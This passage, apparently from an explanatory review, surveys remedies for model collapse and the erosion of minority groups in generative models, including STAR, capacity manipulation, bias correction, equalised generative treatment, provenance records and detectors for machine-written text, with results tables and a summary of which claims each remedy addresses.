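Chains of generators were harder to repair. On CelebA, applying STAR to the generators kept the groups better balanced than the untreated chain did, but didn't make them equal. On FairFace, the generators produced so few faces from the smallest groups that STAR had little to choose from. Repeatedly selecting the same group's generated pictures can also expose that group to more labelling mistakes and speed up its collapse.

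In another experiment, half the training data was real, but people left the data when a classifier served them badly. Applying STAR to the classifiers worked much better here. Fairer classifiers kept the real data balanced, and this data then protected all the groups.

STAR simulates algorithmic reparation, an idea from a 2021 paper by Davis, Williams and Yang. Fairness methods usually try to equalise a measure such as accuracy across groups, which assumes that the labels are right, even though past discrimination may have shaped them. For example, US government maps from the 1930s graded neighbourhoods as hazardous for lending because Black or Jewish people lived there, and a model that predicted those grades accurately would repeat the injustice. Reparation instead favours people whom earlier decisions harmed, and can mean not using a model at all.

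STAR makes ordinary fairness scores hard to interpret. On the handwritten digits, it kept narrowing the gap in how often each group got the favourable label. But the equalised odds difference grew after generation 15, because that measure counts a favourable label as an error when it contradicts the original data. Wyllie and colleagues used equal quotas as a simple target and don't claim that meeting them amounts to justice.

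### Reserving part of the model

Even with balanced batches, common classes could take up most of a model's capacity. In *Improving Diffusion Models for Class-Imbalanced Training Data via Capacity Manipulation*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in diffusion models, which generate a picture by removing noise in steps. When they pruned the 10% of parameters closest to zero, the loss rose proportionally more for rare classes.

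Their remedy splits each matrix (table) of parameters into two parts:

W = W_general + B·A

B and A are much smaller matrices, so their product can hold only a limited amount of information. Training adds an extra term to the ordinary loss:

weight × (whole model's prediction − general part's prediction)²

The weight is positive for common classes, which pulls the two predictions together, so the general part must handle those classes by itself. The weight is negative for rare classes, which pushes the predictions apart and lets B·A learn what is specific to those classes. When one of two classes is 100 times as common as the other, the weights are about +1.96 and −1.96. After training, the developer adds the parts together, so the finished model is no larger or slower than an ordinary one.

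Hong and colleagues measured quality with FID, a distance between generated and real pictures. A lower FID is better. In both datasets below, the most common class had 100 times as many pictures as the rarest.

| Pictures | Ordinary training | Capacity manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ, women (common) | 7.1 | 6.8 |
| CelebA-HQ, men (rare) | 16.4 | 12.8 |
| CIFAR-100, commonest third of classes | 14.1 | 11.7 |
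| CIFAR-100, rarest third of classes | 22.2 | 18.7 |

The method improved results on the common classes as well as the rare ones. In comparison, showing the model rare classes more often worsened overall FID on CIFAR-100 from 10.2 to 11.4. The general part alone scored 29.4 on the rarest third of classes, which suggests that B·A held much of what the model had learned about them. The method also improved results when fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on an uneven collection of paintings. It needs class labels and some extra parameters during training.

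Hong and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified two-class setting, the majority's dominance grows with dataset size. "Dominance" here means the share of parameter matrices whose updates mostly follow the majority. The minority's error can still fall as its own examples increase, so this result does not establish Claim 2.

### Correcting biased estimates

The usual way to fit a generator is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the training data most probable. The resulting estimates can be statistically biased, meaning that their average over many datasets differs from the true value.

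Suppose we estimate an unknown limit from ten random numbers between 0 and that limit. Maximum likelihood picks the largest of the ten, which on average is 10/11 of the true limit. If each new set of ten numbers is drawn from the range estimated in the previous generation, the estimate shrinks to an average of 39% of the original limit after ten generations. Multiplying each estimate by 11/10 keeps the average equal to the original limit.

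Nobody knows the right correction for a neural network in advance. *Improving Fairness and Mitigating MADness in Generative Models* (Mayer, Luzi and colleagues, 2024) approximates it with a hypernetwork, a network that takes in data and outputs the parameters of a generator. The generator produces new data, from which the hypernetwork estimates a second set of parameters. Training penalises any difference between the two sets.

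They tested this on handwritten digits, with 3 as the common digit and 6 as the rare one. The table shows FID before and after the change in method. (They calculated FID with a different network, so the scores aren't comparable with those above.)

| Number of 3s for each 6 | FID for 6s | FID for 3s |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.05 → 0.97 | 0.67 → 0.45 |
| 5 | 2.62 → 2.05 | 0.41 → 0.46 |
| 10 | 3.98 → 2.98 | 0.31 → 0.45 |
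| 20 | 9.91 → 6.03 | 0.23 → 0.41 |

The 6s gained more when they were rarer. But the 3s got worse at every ratio except 2 to 1, and at 20 to 1 overall FID worsened from 0.61 to 0.86. A big advantage of the training is that it needs no group labels.

Mayer and colleagues also trained generators on their own output, using CIFAR-10. The ordinary generator collapsed after three generations, while theirs lost only a little quality. They didn't report results for separate classes in that test. Their method has to generate data throughout training, which takes a lot of computation for diffusion models.

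### Equal shares with unequal quality

A generator can produce the right number of pictures of each group and still draw one group badly. *Equalized Generative Treatment* (Vérine, Pinot and Le Bronnec, 2026) gives an example with two groups of equal size. Several models generate both groups in the correct shares and have the same overall error of 1. One has nearly equal errors for the two groups, while another has an error of 0.02 for one and 1.98 for the other.

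They found such gaps in real models after matching the shares of men and women to those in the data. On FFHQ, a dataset of faces, recall (how much of the real variety the model covers) differed by up to 7.7 percentage points between the sexes. For Wikipedia biographies written by language models, the difference reached 15.1 points. Across all their experiments, errors in the groups' shares were almost uncorrelated with gaps in quality.

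Their criterion, equalised generative treatment, therefore compares quality directly:

|D(group 1) − D(group 2)| ≤ δ

D is the distance between the real and generated examples of a group, and δ is the largest gap allowed. To bring the model closer to meeting this limit, the method fine-tunes it on whichever group currently has the highest loss, as group DRO does for classifiers. In a diffusion model, the method chooses the group with the highest loss separately at each noise level.

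On faces, this cut the gap in precision (how realistic the output is) from 2.0 points to 0.1 in one model, and the gap in recall from 4.2 to 0.2. However, recall fell for both groups. It fell from 91.7% to 86.6% for the better-served group, and the gaps imply that it fell from about 87.5% to between 86% and 87% for the other.

The effect on language models was smaller. In a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, the precision gap fell from 25.4 points to 22.3 and the recall gap from 15.1 to 12.9. Before the fine-tuning, both gaps were wider in this model than in the 1-billion-parameter version. This is another hint that gaps widen with size, but it doesn't show that a larger model is worse for either sex.

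### Several models in place of one

When Hodel and West divided the training data among several copies of a model, the best number of copies depended on how many rounds the copies trained on their pooled output. For the 125-million-parameter model, one copy was best over the first three rounds, but four were best over ten.

Adding copies leaves less data for each one because the total stays the same. With 16 copies, each received about 50,000 of the 800,000 tokens and made much worse predictions at first. The small models did not make up for this within ten rounds. Replacing 10% of the generated text with real text mostly helped the single model, so the advantage of having several shrank.

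Hodel and West suggest subsidising models that serve minority communities. Their main experiment can't show whether this would preserve a community's language, because they divided the text at random. In a smaller test, they trained two models on different text collections and tested each on its own kind of text. The pair did better than one model trained and tested on both collections. But a separate model for a small language would have little text to learn from, and it would lose the benefit of training on related languages, which Chang and colleagues measured.

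### Real data and records of its origin

The data limits all these methods. Keeping old real data prevents the worst forms of collapse, but a community with little writing online also needs new material. The results on FairFace suggest that collecting equal numbers of examples from every group may not be enough.

Working with a community can produce better labels as well as more data. For example, disability experts labelled pictures for Xu and colleagues. This kind of work is slow, and Wyllie and colleagues call for more recognition and safer conditions for the people who do it.

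They also recommend provenance records like those that archives keep. If each text had a record of who wrote it and whether a machine had translated it, developers could keep a community's own writing without guessing its origin from the style. Most existing web text has no such record.

A publication date is a partial substitute. Ozaman (2026), in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, gathered 3,811 Kazakh passages that were online before ChatGPT's release. But an old date didn't guarantee good text. Ozaman, a native speaker, checked a random sample of 52 passages and judged only 33 to be sound. Five of the others read like machine translation.

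### Detecting generated text

Without records, developers can try to detect generated text automatically. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, trained a detector to estimate the probability that a machine wrote each passage, then used those estimates to resample the training data. This prevented collapse in chains of two small language models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, and improved performance when there was enough human text. They measured average performance and variety, but not the effects on particular dialects or groups.

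They also tested a remedy that needs no extra resources: leaving the model's word probabilities unchanged when it generates text. After nine generations of training on generated text, SmolLM2's perplexity had risen from 13.4 to only 14.8 with unchanged probabilities, compared with 23.7 at a temperature of 0.9. GPT-2 did worse with unchanged probabilities, reaching a perplexity of 58.6 compared with 44.5 at 0.9, so this setting isn't a dependable fix.

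Using detectors to remove machine-written text can backfire in uncommon languages. Ozaman tested five public detectors trained on English. The worst flagged 81.4% of the human Kazakh passages as machine-written, but only 52.2% of the passages from the main set of text generators. If half of a Kazakh collection were machine-written, deleting everything it flagged would raise the machine-written share to about 72%.

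Ozaman then built a detector for Kazakh, which flagged 0.9% of human passages and caught 85.2% of the text from generators represented in its training data. In the same example, it would cut the machine-written share to about 13%. But it caught only 61.3% of text from two models built for Kazakh, and Ozaman chose the detector's settings after seeing test results. The detector also required thousands of examples in Kazakh, and many smaller languages may not have that many.

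Uncommon varieties of English can cause similar errors. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes a test in which seven detectors misclassified more than half of a set of essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated, but almost none by American eighth-graders. The detectors made far fewer errors after ChatGPT improved the vocabulary of the non-native essays. A developer using such a detector could therefore throw out people's own writing and keep the AI-edited version.

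This bias doesn't appear everywhere. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that essays by non-native speakers of Czech were, on average, less predictable than those by native speakers. Ozaman also cites a Czech replication that found no systematic bias. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), the detection company Turnitin reported a significant difference for non-native English writers only in texts under 300 words. Many web posts and comments are shorter than that.

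### Generating more examples of a minority

Developers can also use a model to generate extra examples of a group. This is most promising when the model can portray the group well but rarely does, as with the rare attributes that Sreelatha and colleagues elicited by naming them in the prompt. It works badly when the model has never learned to portray the group.

The formula for mixed data from *Strong Model Collapse* gives a rough idea of when extra examples help. Suppose a group has 100 real examples with ten features each, and σ² is 1. The error is about 10/100 = 0.1. Adding 900 generated examples changes it to

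10/1,000 + 0.9² × c² = 0.01 + 0.81c²

where c² measures how wrong the generator is about this group. The extra examples help only if c² is below about 0.11. With 10,000 real examples and 90,000 generated ones, c² would have to be below about 0.001. So generated examples can help most when real ones are scarce, but that is also when the generator is likely to know least about the group.

A generator can misrepresent a group by stereotyping it. Suppose a developer adds generated pictures of female surgeons to a dataset until it has equal numbers of men and women, but nearly all the women in those pictures are young and slim. The next model then learns that female surgeons are young and slim. Prompting the generator for a range of ages and body types would help, as would having surgeons check a sample.

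### Which claims the remedies address

| Remedy | Claims | Needs group or class labels? | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAR | 3 | Yes | Lower accuracy in some tests |
| Capacity manipulation | 1 | Yes | Extra parameters during training |
| Bias correction | 3 | No | Worse quality for the majority |
| Equalised generative treatment | 1 and 2 | Yes | Lower recall for the better-served group |
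| Several models | 3 and 4 | No | Less data for each model |
| Real data with provenance | 2 and 3 | To check who is missing | Slow, skilled work |
| Detecting generated text | 3 | No | Loss of unusual human writing |
| Generated minority examples | 2 | Yes | Copied stereotypes |

A method can help preserve minority groups without being evidence that larger models lose them. Capacity manipulation, for example, addresses a shortage of capacity, which a larger model should also ease. Equalised generative treatment reduces gaps in quality between groups, whether they come from the model's size, its data or something else.

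Claim 4 requires testing a remedy for generated data at more than one model size, and only the experiment with several models did this. The larger models gained more from the remedy, but that result is for average text, and nobody has yet repeated the test with a minority language or dialect.
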